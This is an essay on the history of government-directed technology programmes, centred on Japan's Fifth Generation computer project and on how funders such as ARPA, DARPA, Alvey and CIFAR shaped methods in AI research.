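Logic programs looked well suited to parallel machines, which divide work among many processors. In an ordinary program, one step may overwrite a number that the next step needs, so it is hard to tell which steps can safely run at the same time. The facts and rules above mean the same thing in any order. If Anna had five children, five processors could each look for one child's children. Ueda (1989), in *Parallelism in Logic Programming*, notes that researchers had pointed out this fit since the early days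 of logic programming. But most of these tasks are tiny, and sending one to another processor can take longer than doing it on the spot.

Logic also seemed a natural language for AI, since many researchers at the time built "expert systems" from rules that human experts gave them. The Japanese planners hoped that one kind of language could both express knowledge and keep a thousand processors busy. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis".

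### The ministry's plan

After years of help from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), Japanese companies had largely caught up with foreign computer makers by the late 1970s. The ministry now wanted a riskier project that would produce original technology and share it with the world. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account of the planning from Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leading researchers. Earlier generations of computers had differed in their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips, but the fifth was to change how computers worked by abandoning the standard design, in which a processor fetches and carries out one instruction at a time.

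A committee began work in 1979 and held well over a hundred meetings. Besides machines based on logic, it discussed supercomputers for scientific calculation, powerful workstations and networks of specialised machines. But it compared these options on paper, and it had settled the objectives by the end of 1980. The plan called for a prototype with about a thousand processors and a speed of between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

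In 1982 MITI and the computer industry set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology, or ICOT, to run the project. The manufacturers lent it staff, and Ishikawa puts the number of young engineers at around 100. MITI paid the whole budget of about ¥54 billion, but had to negotiate the funding with the Ministry of Finance every year.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Approximate budget |
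|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–92 | Complete prototype | ¥25 billion |

ICOT's engineers started with the personal sequential inference machine (PSI), a single-processor workstation designed to run an extended version of Prolog. They wrote its operating system entirely in that language. Next they connected PSI processors to make a parallel machine. This saved a good deal of work because only the network controller had to be new, according to ICOT's description of *Multi-PSI*. The final product was the parallel inference machine (PIM), which they built in five versions to compare different hardware.

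The project changed languages partway through because Prolog could not describe several activities that run at once and exchange information. Furukawa calls this a serious problem inherent to the language. ICOT studied newer languages by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in London and Ehud Shapiro in Israel. Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1.

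In KL1 each rule has a guard, a test that must succeed before the machine may use the rule. If several rules pass, the machine picks one and never goes back to the others. A process that lacks information it needs waits until another process supplies it, so the programmer does not have to coordinate the processes by hand. This design suits parallel machines well but gives up Prolog's automatic search.

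A two-line program for joining lists shows what was lost. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test whether a system counts as Prolog. The program can join [1, 2] to [3], and it can also run backwards. Given only the result [1, 2], Prolog finds all three pairs of lists that produce it: an empty list and [1, 2]; [1] and [2]; or [1, 2] and an empty list. The equivalent KL1 program would wait for another process to supply the first list.

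### Targets and results

| | Plan of 1981 | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | About 1,000 | Hundreds (512 in the PIM/p version) |
| Speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 100–150 million LIPS |
| Software | A logic language as the link between hardware and software | PIMOS, an operating system of about 133,000 lines, mostly or entirely in KL1 |
| Uses | "Knowledge information processing" | Demonstrations |

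The machines reached the bottom of the planned range of speeds. Bibel credits the project with 100 million LIPS, as does *Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992). *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives 150 million. ICOT's leaflet *What is PIM?* gives about 250 million for the 512-processor version, but that figure seems to come from multiplying the speed of one processor by 512, as if dividing up the work took no time. The figure also counts "reductions", the steps of a KL1 program, while running the list-joining program.

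The LIPS (logical inferences per second) reported here are not quite the units in the plan. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, praises the result but admits that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". A KL1 machine keeps no record of untried alternatives, so each of its steps probably involves less work than a Prolog step. Either way, a customer can learn little from a count of logical steps about how quickly a machine will do a useful job.

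The best evidence that the Fifth Generation machines were powerful came from mathematics. A theorem prover written at ICOT solved some open problems, one of them in three hours on 256 processors. Stickel estimates that a single processor of the same kind would have needed a month. The parallel run used 768 processor-hours, or 32 days, so by that estimate dividing the work lost almost no efficiency. Most programs are harder to divide, though, and few customers needed a theorem prover.

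### What the outside evaluators thought

In June 1992 ICOT asked foreign researchers to evaluate the project. They knew it well, but many of them had a stake in it. Evan Tick had worked there for a year, Clark and Shapiro had developed KL1's forerunners, and Bibel, who had known the project's leaders since 1979, conceded that he might be biased. Shapiro (1992) joked that the evaluation workshop resembled psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present, as one member after another of the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up to praise the project and ask for ICOT to continue. We can probably believe the faults such people found, but should be more cautious about their praise.

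They admired KL1 and its operating system, PIMOS, above all. Many people had thought logic too slow for ordinary computing and unsuitable for an operating system, which must constantly track changes, but PIMOS proved that an operating system could be built this way. Bibel went further and claimed that logic speeds up software production by orders of magnitude, but nobody had run a fair comparison. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed the claims for KL1's ease of use but warned ICOT that outsiders would not believe them until people uninvolved in developing the technology could repeat its experiments.

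The evaluators also praised what the project did for its staff. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) describes engineers from rival companies working together, using electronic mail and publishing abroad, all of which was unusual in Japanese corporate research in the early 1980s. ICOT produced unusually many PhDs for a Japanese laboratory, and several of its researchers became professors. Some changed employers, which surprised companies used to lifetime employment.

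The hardware drew most of the criticism. Shapiro reports that most speakers at the workshop thought it less important in the long term than the software, and that some called spending so much on it a mistake. Clark asked whether ICOT had needed to build five versions of the PIM. The speakers also agreed that the software had less influence than it might have because it ran only on the project's own machines.

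The applications were the other weak point. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought they were well made but knew of similar experiments on ordinary computers. Shapiro concluded that they had shown logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. He and others had expected its superiority to be beyond doubt by 1992 and commercial products to be well on their way. Bibel put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he considered this the wrong test for basic research.

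### Why computing went another way

Cheap general-purpose processors explain much of this. By 1992, according to Clark, the latest Prolog compilers ran about as fast on a $5,000 workstation as on a PSI, and the workstation came with the usual Unix tools. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor.) The makers of Lisp machines, built for another language popular in AI research, had already lost their market to cheaper general-purpose machines.

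Stickel explains that a specialised processor is faster at its own task but has fewer buyers to share the cost of developing it. Suppose the cost is $50 million. With 5,000 buyers it adds $10,000 to the price of each machine, and with 5 million buyers it adds $10. The company with more buyers can then afford to develop a better processor. Ordinary processors became roughly 50% faster each year from the mid-1980s. At that rate, they make up a threefold disadvantage in less than three years, so a specialised machine can lose its advantage while engineers are still building it.

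Furukawa's figures show the speed of a single inference processor quadrupling every three years, or about 59% a year, which suggests that ordinary processors did not simply improve faster, as is often said. ICOT's hardware seems to have kept up in speed but lost on price, while better compilers allowed ordinary processors to run logic programs more efficiently. Tick criticises ICOT for trying to skip a generation of microprocessors that Japanese companies had not yet learned to design. In ICOT's defence, Stickel points out that nobody yet sold a large parallel machine that would have suited its research. ICOT had to build one, though it could have used standard processors.

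The hardware can't be the whole explanation. A follow-on project in 1993 and 1994 adapted KL1 to ordinary Unix computers, and the software was free, yet KL1 never came into wide use. Most of the money and excitement had gone by then, so this was an imperfect test, but a language that programmers badly wanted would probably have found users anyway.

I think a shortage of users was the most important cause. ICOT's staff and contractors wrote the demonstration programs themselves. Shapiro called this an artificial arrangement and argued that people who need an application should develop it. He proposed giving about 50 outside research groups ¥10 million a year each to use the system, but did not propose this until June 1992, during the project's eleventh and last year. It would have cost roughly a tenth of the project's average annual budget. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that the applications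 never got beyond demonstrations, and that the lack of anything customers found effective helped disillusion the Japanese manufacturers.

In the successful cases, early customers had a strong reason to buy. Light-water reactors let submarines stay under water, solar cells kept satellites transmitting, and lithium-ion batteries made video cameras and phones lighter. Nobody had a comparable need for millions of logical inferences per second, so the inference machines never had a niche market in which to become cheaper.

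The choice of language added to the problem. Feigenbaum and Shrobe blame ICOT's reliance on Prolog, which was outside the mainstream, and KL1 was even further outside it. KL1 forced C programmers to start again and lacked the automatic search that Prolog programmers had. This fits Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, in which a bigger technological leap destroys more of a producer's skill. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, urged ICOT to restore a controlled form of search. Stickel wanted programmers to be able to combine KL1 with procedures in other languages so that they would not have to rewrite working software.

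Hewitt (2009), in *Middle History of Logic Programming*, objects on principle. Hewitt, who had developed a rival approach to concurrency, rejects the belief of some logic programmers that all computation could be understood as deduction. He sees KL1's departure from Prolog as a sign that the central hypothesis was wrong. Bibel admits that KL1 is not a purely logical language but calls it the best compromise available at the time. Either way, ICOT changed its language when it met a serious problem, so it was not simply following the plan of 1981, though it never reconsidered its commitment to logic.

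Finally, the approach handled perception and learning poorly. In a hand-written logic program, somebody has to state every fact and rule. This works for family trees and theorems, but nobody can write down the rules by which people recognise a face or a spoken word. MITI's next large computing programme, Real World Computing, which began in 1992, gave much more attention to neural networks and pattern recognition. The weakness in perception and learning largely explains why later AI was not based on logic programming. It explains much less about the project's commercial failure by 1992, because systems that learned from data had hardly any market then either. Neural networks would also not have been an obvious choice in 1981.

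A better-run project would therefore probably not have made logic programming dominant, though using standard processors and having an early group of users might have given it a larger niche.

### The case for the project as research

The project's defenders say critics are judging basic research as if it were product development. They have a point, since MITI wanted to contribute to science and to change foreign opinions of Japan. Michard writes that by 1992 Japan plainly counted as a partner in computer science, which it hardly had ten or fifteen years earlier. The project also prompted rival programmes in the United States and Europe, and it advanced concurrent programming, the writing of software in which many activities run at once. Tick noticed that mainstream operating systems were starting to break work into small parallel threads too, although their designers had come to the idea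 from the opposite direction.

But ICOT was also supposed to deliver a new kind of computer for widespread use. Bibel says the public mistook the broad vision in the first report for the final targets. The ministry was partly to blame for this, because the vision helped to attract money and attention.

The training benefits are real, but they don't justify a commitment to one design. Tick concedes that the hardware makers could presumably have gained their experience by building ordinary parallel computers. He recommended a permanent institute of computer science, which he expected to bring the same benefits without the pressure to produce advanced products by a deadline.

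A counterargument is that people work harder for a definite vision than for a general research fund. Shapiro attributed the success of such a project to its leaders' coherent vision and the enthusiasm it created. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the shared plan the most valuable part, because it gathered the best available knowledge and spread it through Japanese industry. But a ministry can give researchers a common problem without telling them which programming language to use.

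### Breeder reactors, synthetic fuels and wind turbines

The US Atomic Energy Commission made a similar commitment when it concentrated its advanced-reactor money on sodium-cooled breeders. Its main project was a demonstration plant on the Clinch River in Tennessee, which Congress authorised in the early 1970s. A breeder produces more fuel than it uses, so it would have been valuable if uranium had become scarce and demand for electricity had kept growing as fast as in the 1960s. Neither happened, so even a technically perfect plant would no longer have been needed. The estimated cost rose from about $400 million to several billion, while electricity companies had promised only around $250 million, so taxpayers faced nearly all of the increase. President Carter tried to stop the project in 1977 because breeders make plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Its supporters in Congress kept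 it going until 1983, when the Senate refused further money. By then the project had cost more than $1.5 billion, and the reactor had not been built.

American support for synthetic fuels also depended on a forecast that oil would stay expensive. In 1980, after the second sharp rise in oil prices in a decade, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. It set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, and envisaged support of up to $88 billion. Several processes could qualify, so this was a commitment to a type of fuel more than to a single design. But oil became cheaper, which undercut all of the processes, and Congress abolished the corporation in December 1985 after it had supported only a few projects. One large plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, did work. It had a separate federal loan guarantee and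 made gas from coal for decades, although its original owners defaulted on the loan in 1985.

Wind power offers a better comparison, because several countries worked on the same problem at the same time in different ways. *Bricolage Versus Breakthrough* (Garud and Karnøe, 2003) compares the American and Danish efforts. In the United States, NASA and companies such as Boeing used aerospace engineering to design light, efficient turbines, mostly with two blades, and moved quickly to outputs of 2 megawatts or more. Germany went straight to Growian, a 3-megawatt turbine with a rotor 100 metres across, which ran for only a few hundred hours before its owners took it down. Danish companies, several of them makers of farm machinery, started with heavy three-bladed turbines of a few tens of kilowatts. They sold these to farmers and cooperatives, repaired what broke and made the next model a little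 bigger.

Danish buyers could also learn from one another, because turbine owners published the output and faults of the various models. A national test station had to approve a turbine before its buyer could claim a government subsidy. By the mid-1980s Danish manufacturers were supplying many of the turbines for California's wind farm boom. *Signs of Hubris* (Heymann 1998) reports that between 1975 and 1988 the US government spent about twenty times as much as Denmark on wind research, and Germany about five times as much.

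Danish and Californian subsidies paid for much of the demand, so this was not a case of the free market beating the state. The Danish government also funded large experimental turbines, but they had little influence on the industry. Modern turbines are far larger than Growian, so building big was not a bad idea in itself. But they have three blades and descend mainly from the small Danish machines. The American and German engineers tried to build very large turbines before they had learned which parts fail over years of bad weather.

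### Why the successes are better known

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen, Roger Noll and their colleagues assessed six US government programmes to develop technology for commercial use: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuels and solar cells. They judged only the satellite programme a clear success, and the government ended it anyway. The solar programme had made good progress before politicians cut it sharply. They considered the other four almost complete failures. Clinch River may even have slowed the development of nuclear technology, because it used so much of the research budget.

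Cohen and Noll blame politics more than bad engineering. A big demonstration plant brings far more jobs to a single district than research on several small alternatives does, so politicians tend to favour large projects before the research is ready. Once contractors and workers depend on a project, it becomes hard to cancel, even when the technical and economic case for it has collapsed. If they are right, a government that commits to one design will often keep it too long, even if its first choice was sensible.

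The six programmes are not a random sample. Large projects attract more political interest than small ones, so they may also fail more often. When Cohen and Noll gave their verdict in 1991, solar power was still far too expensive for general use, but much of the technology that later made it cheap came from the American research of the 1970s and early 1980s. They would probably have judged the solar programme more favourably thirty years later, though it is hard to imagine them doing the same for Clinch River.

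A list of everything one agency tried is less open to selection. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, goes through MITI's earlier joint projects in software, including those that nobody outside Japan had heard of. These are the six that had ended by 1986:

| Project | Funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Software Company, 1966–72 | ¥2 billion | Failed to produce a common programming language |
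| Software packages, 1970–78 | ¥10 billion | Acquired 70 programs, which had little appeal |
| Pattern recognition, 1971–80 | ¥22 billion | Led to address readers for post offices and better displays |
| Software modules, 1973–76 | ¥3 billion | Little or no software that customers wanted |
| Software production technology, 1976–81 | ¥7.5 billion | About 20 tools, which never spread widely |
| Software maintenance, 1981–86 | ¥5 billion | Tools not good enough for wide distribution |

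Only one of the six projects, on pattern recognition, led to successful products. It received 44% of the money, so the record looks better when measured by funding than by number of projects. Some of the failures taught companies useful skills, as the Fifth Generation project did.

The software production project of 1976 made mistakes that ICOT partly repeated. Its members wrote tools for PL/I, which seemed a neutral choice between Fortran, used by engineers, and Cobol, used by businesses. PL/I was powerful but hard to learn, and it never became a general standard. Most of the tools were also designed for programmers who submitted a program and waited for the results, just as programmers were beginning to work directly at a terminal. Cusumano notes that the project could have changed course, but the companies kept to the original plans.

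People rarely cite projects like these as precedents, because a failed design leaves little behind to make anyone curious. The light-water reactor is still in use, so anyone who looks into its history learns of the Navy's role. Suppose governments try 20 times to steer a technology and succeed 5 times. If people remember 4 of the successes but only 3 of the 15 failures, steering will seem to work 57% of the time instead of 25%. Critics of government can instead underestimate the success rate, because expensive failures lead to public inquiries and modest successes usually don't.

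We cannot estimate a reliable success rate from these cases, but we can use them to check whether proposed conditions for success are sufficient or necessary. The Fifth Generation project had a decade of steady funding, able engineers, a clear vision and working prototypes, so those things together are not enough. An early customer with an urgent need is not essential, since the Danish turbine makers sold ordinary electricity generators to people who could have bought power from the grid. The makers did have paying users from the start, and each turbine was small enough that they could afford to find its faults.

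## How funders have shifted methods within AI

Danish turbine makers could support themselves by selling to farmers, but for most of AI's history, researchers had few customers and depended on a small number of patrons, above all the US Department of Defense and its research agency, ARPA (later renamed DARPA). ARPA could fund a laboratory generously, and it had firm views about which research was worth doing. Even so, it probably changed AI methods most through a programme that let researchers choose their own methods.

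### Neural networks in the 1960s

Symbolic AI, which includes logic programming and expert systems, applies explicit rules to symbols. A neural network consists of many simple units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) presented one such network, psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, to the press. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. At the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct 97 times out of 100.

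A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, it outputs 1 if:

w1·x1 + w2·x2 > θ

The training procedure raises the weights of the active inputs when the perceptron wrongly outputs 0 and lowers them when it wrongly outputs 1. Rosenblatt showed that this procedure finds suitable weights in a finite number of steps if they exist.

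For some tasks, no suitable weights exist. The simplest is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. That requires each weight, w1 and w2, to exceed the threshold θ, so w1 + w2 must be more than 2θ. But θ can't be negative, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, and w1 + w2 can't exceed θ, because the output must also be 0 when both inputs are 1. No weights meet all of these conditions. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem by firing only when both inputs are 1 and then suppressing the output. In the 1960s, however, nobody had a reliable way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

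Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out to prove what perceptrons could not do, and published the results as *Perceptrons* in 1969. Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that money was one of the pair's motives. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere." The book offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to several layers would be sterile.

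Papert (1988) himself mocked the common story that this book killed neural network research, calling it a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. The dates don't support the story either, because two of the three main American groups had left the field several years earlier. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers and failed. Around 1965 Widrow turned to adaptive antennas, where his learning rule worked very well, and Bell Laboratories later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

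The other group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), was running out of money and ideas. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach its researchers Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, and proposed to build a mobile robot called Shakey. Charles Rosen, who led the effort, recalled that it took up to two years to sell the idea to ARPA, partly because some of the people the group had to convince disliked perceptrons.

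Rosenblatt carried on but could not get the large grants he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of ONR told Olazaran that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. A colleague at Cornell remembered Rosenblatt having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the 1970 defence budget that limited the Pentagon to research with direct military relevance. The two men disagree about the sums, but the amendment came too late to explain why the field shrank in the mid-1960s. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

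Olazaran argues that symbolic AI won with help from ARPA and the growing power of digital computers, not because it was technically superior, and that people came to see it as superior because it had won. He is right that Minsky and Papert had no proof about larger networks. But his own interviews show three teams stuck on the same technical problem, and Widrow says he left because he could not solve it. Funding had a clearer effect on what researchers moved to next. ARPA would pay for a robot that reasoned with symbols, so the SRI group became a leading centre of symbolic AI.

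A bigger grant probably would not have saved the perceptron. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless. The missing idea was mathematical and needed little funding. A perceptron's units switch abruptly from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust it. If the units respond smoothly instead, researchers can use calculus to work out how much each weight in every layer contributes to the error. This method, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986 through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Paul Werbos had described it in his doctoral thesis in 1974, and engineers were using closely related calculations to plan flight paths in the early 1960s.

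ARPA's preference for symbolic AI probably prolonged the decline of neural network research but did not start it. If a few more people had kept working on how to train multilayer networks, they might have found backpropagation ten years earlier, though the computers of the time could have trained only tiny networks with it.

### How a shared test changed speech recognition

In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme to build machines that could understand speech. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, the machines were meant to handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with errors in fewer than 10% of cases. A mistake counted as an error only if it would have made the machine do the wrong thing.

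Most of the teams relied on expert knowledge about sounds and grammar. Carnegie Mellon University's Hearsay-II, for example, had separate modules for sounds, words and sentences, which exchanged hypotheses through a shared "blackboard." Harpy, from the same university, was much simpler and most clearly met the target. Its designers turned all the permitted sentences into one large network of sounds, and the program looked for the path that best matched the recording. But the teams had chosen their own tasks and grammars, and Harpy's grammar allowed far fewer possible words at each point than some of the others, so nobody could tell how much of its success was due to the method. The programme ended in 1976, and ARPA did not fund the follow-on that researchers had hoped for.

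In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) blames the lack of funding that followed on John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had accused the field of glamour and deceit. But Pierce's attack on speech recognition appeared in 1969, two years before ARPA started its programme, so it can't be the whole explanation. DARPA was supporting the field again by February 1986, when it sponsored a workshop whose proceedings appear in *Speech Recognition* (DARPA, 1986).

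Charles Wayne, the official who restarted the funding, did so by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe no other kind of programme could have won support in America at the time. From 1987 DARPA organised most of its speech and language research around "common tasks" with formal scoring. The original purpose was to guard against fraud, according to the abstract of a 2011 conference talk from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

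Under the common task method, every team built its system using the same transcribed recordings. The organisers kept back other recordings until the test date, when each team ran its system on them and submitted the output. A government standards body, now called NIST, compared the output with the correct transcripts. The teams then met to see all the scores and explain how their systems worked, and soon began preparing for the next test.

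The usual score was the word error rate:

Word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. Suppose someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the system writes "show ships in the old golf." It left out "all", added "old" and replaced "gulf" with "golf", so it made three errors on six spoken words, an error rate of 50%.

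Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had been developing a statistical approach to speech since the early 1970s. For a recording A, the system looks for the sequence of words W that gives the highest value of:

P(A|W) · P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, which the IBM group estimated from the preceding few words. If "in the" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of naval messages and "gulf" follows it 50 times, the probability of "gulf" is 0.05. The probability of "golf" might be 0.0001. Even if the recording sounds twice as much like "golf", the system will choose "gulf", because 1 × 0.05 is far more than 2 × 0.0001. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2011) notes in its account of Jelinek's work that the machine does not need to understand the sentence to do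 this.

The common task method favoured statistical systems, although DARPA did not require anyone to use them. A statistical system could automatically improve its estimates with every new shared recording, while a linguist had to study the recordings and write more rules, which might conflict with the old ones. The score also counted every word equally, so a system gained more from small improvements on common phrases than from an elegant rule for a rare construction. Teams could also test a change with the scoring program and keep it if the error rate fell, without having to agree on why it had worked.

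The meetings then spread the successful methods, because researchers with a poor score could see who had done better and hear how they did it. They could switch gradually, for example by keeping their own grammar and adding a table of word probabilities. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's terms, this was a small technological leap that preserved most of a team's skill. Teams that wanted DARPA to renew their funding had a strong reason to switch.

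In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore, who worked on formal grammars, recalls that when he first heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure Jelinek's statistical approach could not be useful. About five years later he began to meet Jelinek often, including at DARPA meetings, and he and much of his field gradually came to appreciate statistics.

Carnegie Mellon changed methods too. In the late 1980s Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student there, built a statistical system called Sphinx and tested it on DARPA's shared task, which had a vocabulary of 997 words. Sphinx recognised 96% of the words when a grammar narrowed the choice to about 20 likely words at each point, and 71% without a grammar. Every team used the same task and grammars, so Sphinx's results could be compared with other teams', which had not been possible with Harpy's.

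DARPA's tests probably brought the shift to statistical methods forward by some years and made it more complete. But IBM had paid for the early statistical work, so DARPA did not create the design that won. Cheaper computers and larger collections of text would also have helped statistical methods without DARPA. Liberman, in *Fred Jelinek*, considers Jelinek's part in establishing competitive evaluation even more important than his success in persuading the field to adopt statistics. However, most of the people who tell this story were on the winning side, and Liberman himself ran the consortium that distributed much of the shared data.

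The method later spread to other tasks. In DARPA's GALE translation programme, for instance, yearly tests counted the edits needed to make a machine's translation fluent and accurate, according to NIST's *Past projects*.

Frequent testing can also protect an incumbent. In 1996 Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued in *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates* that a new method usually does worse at first than one researchers have refined for years, so people who need a good score in the next test soon abandon it. Bourlard and Morgan had experienced this themselves while trying to use neural networks for speech. The danger is the same as in Cowan's bandit model, where a planner gives up on a good design after a few early failures. Still, when larger neural networks began to beat the older statistical models around 2010, the shared tests helped convince the rest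 of the field quickly.

### Three answers to Japan

Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed its competitors, and three large programmes started in Britain and the United States within about two years of its launch.

| Programme | Money | Main bets in AI | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (DARPA) | An extra $1 billion, 1983–93 | Expert systems, machine vision and speech, running on parallel computers | Parallel computing, speech tests |
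| Alvey (Britain) | About £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government | "Intelligent knowledge-based systems" | Trained researchers, vision research |
| MCC (American companies) | Fees from member companies | Cyc, a database of common sense | Cyc, as a small company |

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the American programme. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before it was finished. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records, but they were free to reach an unflattering conclusion.

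Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, drew it as a pyramid in which better chip-making facilities would lead to better chips, then faster computers, then AI software and finally machine intelligence. Kahn also saw the programme as a source of patronage for his professional family, as Roland and Shiman put it. To win over the armed forces, DARPA promised a robotic vehicle for the Army, battle-management software for the Navy and a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology.

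The programme never achieved machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman describe how its managers dropped the weak parts, kept the strong ones (mostly hardware) and renamed the result "high performance computing." Expert systems, which the plan had placed near the top of the pyramid, did not become the general-purpose tool DARPA wanted.

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. The robotic vehicle supports this. In the 1980s it could follow a road slowly, but cross-country driving was too hard for it. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a driverless race across the desert, and no vehicle got further than about 7 miles. A year later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. By then they had much cheaper computers, better laser sensors and software that learned from data. But it is easy to call a goal premature in hindsight, and nobody could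 have measured in 1983 whether the technology was ready.

A large programme can also support a challenger unintentionally. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a small neural network to steer a van by watching a human driver, and Strategic Computing provided part of his funding. The speech tests also began under that programme. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what might have happened if Strategic Computing had supported networking instead of AI. That question also relies on hindsight, and DARPA had already paid for much of the technology behind the internet, some of which Kahn designed.

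Britain's Alvey programme covered chips, software engineering and user interfaces as well as AI. A government-commissioned report of 1973 had given AI a bad name, so Alvey's organisers preferred the phrase "intelligent knowledge-based systems." Universities and companies had to apply together, which trained many researchers and built lasting links between the two. The programme did not rescue the British computer industry, and Fujitsu bought most of ICL, the largest manufacturer, in 1990. One of Alvey's more durable results was a way to find corners in an image, which did not come from the knowledge-based methods it mainly backed. Chris Harris and Mike Stephens presented it at Alvey's 1988 vision conference, and programmers still use it.

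In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies based in Texas. Cyc aimed to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked, such as the fact that people stay dead once they die. Lenat estimated in 1986 that he would need about 250,000 rules and 350 years of human labour. His team eventually entered millions of statements, and Cyc became a separate company in the mid-1990s. The company has found some customers but has published few results on shared tests, so outsiders can hardly judge how well Cyc works. Cyc had patient funding for decades, so funders giving up too soon was not the only reason symbolic AI lost.

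### A small grant and a games processor

Interest in neural networks revived after 1986, but by the early 2000s they were out of fashion again. Hinton had moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had offered him a position with little teaching. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a programme on neural computation under his direction, which brought together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Wired magazine later reported that the programme cost less than $400,000 a year.

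At that rate, ten years would cost less than $4 million, or under 0.4% of what Strategic Computing spent. The research itself cost more, because universities and other funders paid most of the members' salaries and laboratory costs. CIFAR mainly paid for meetings and for time to work together. This was valuable because it gave the researchers colleagues who took neural networks seriously at a time when journals and conferences often rejected papers on them. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a network with many layers by first training one layer at a time, which revived interest in what they called deep learning.

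The networks still needed far more computing power than an ordinary processor could provide, and they got it from graphics processors (GPUs), which were developed for video games. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and most of these calculations are independent of one another. A GPU therefore has many small units that do the same arithmetic on different numbers at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A rule-based program gains much less from a GPU, because the result of one test often determines which test comes next.

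In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its GPUs for general calculation. Two years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that a GPU could train some large networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The breakthrough came in 2012 in ImageNet, a contest in which programs identified the objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network for five or six days on two gaming GPUs. The network's five guesses per image missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry.

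Without CIFAR's programme, somebody would probably still have achieved a similar result within a few years of GPUs and large collections of labelled images becoming available. A Swiss group outside the programme, led by Jürgen Schmidhuber, was already winning image-recognition contests in 2011 with neural networks trained on GPUs. CIFAR helped determine who was ready to use the new processors and data, and it may have brought the result forward, which is still a large return on a small grant.

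Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, generalised from this history in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, but neural networks had to wait for a chip designed for another purpose. Meanwhile, symbolic AI suited the processors and languages of the time. Hooker worries that the problem gets worse as chips become more specialised, because an idea that runs badly on them looks like a bad idea. One of her examples is capsule networks, which Hinton had promoted and which use operations that existing AI chips handle poorly.

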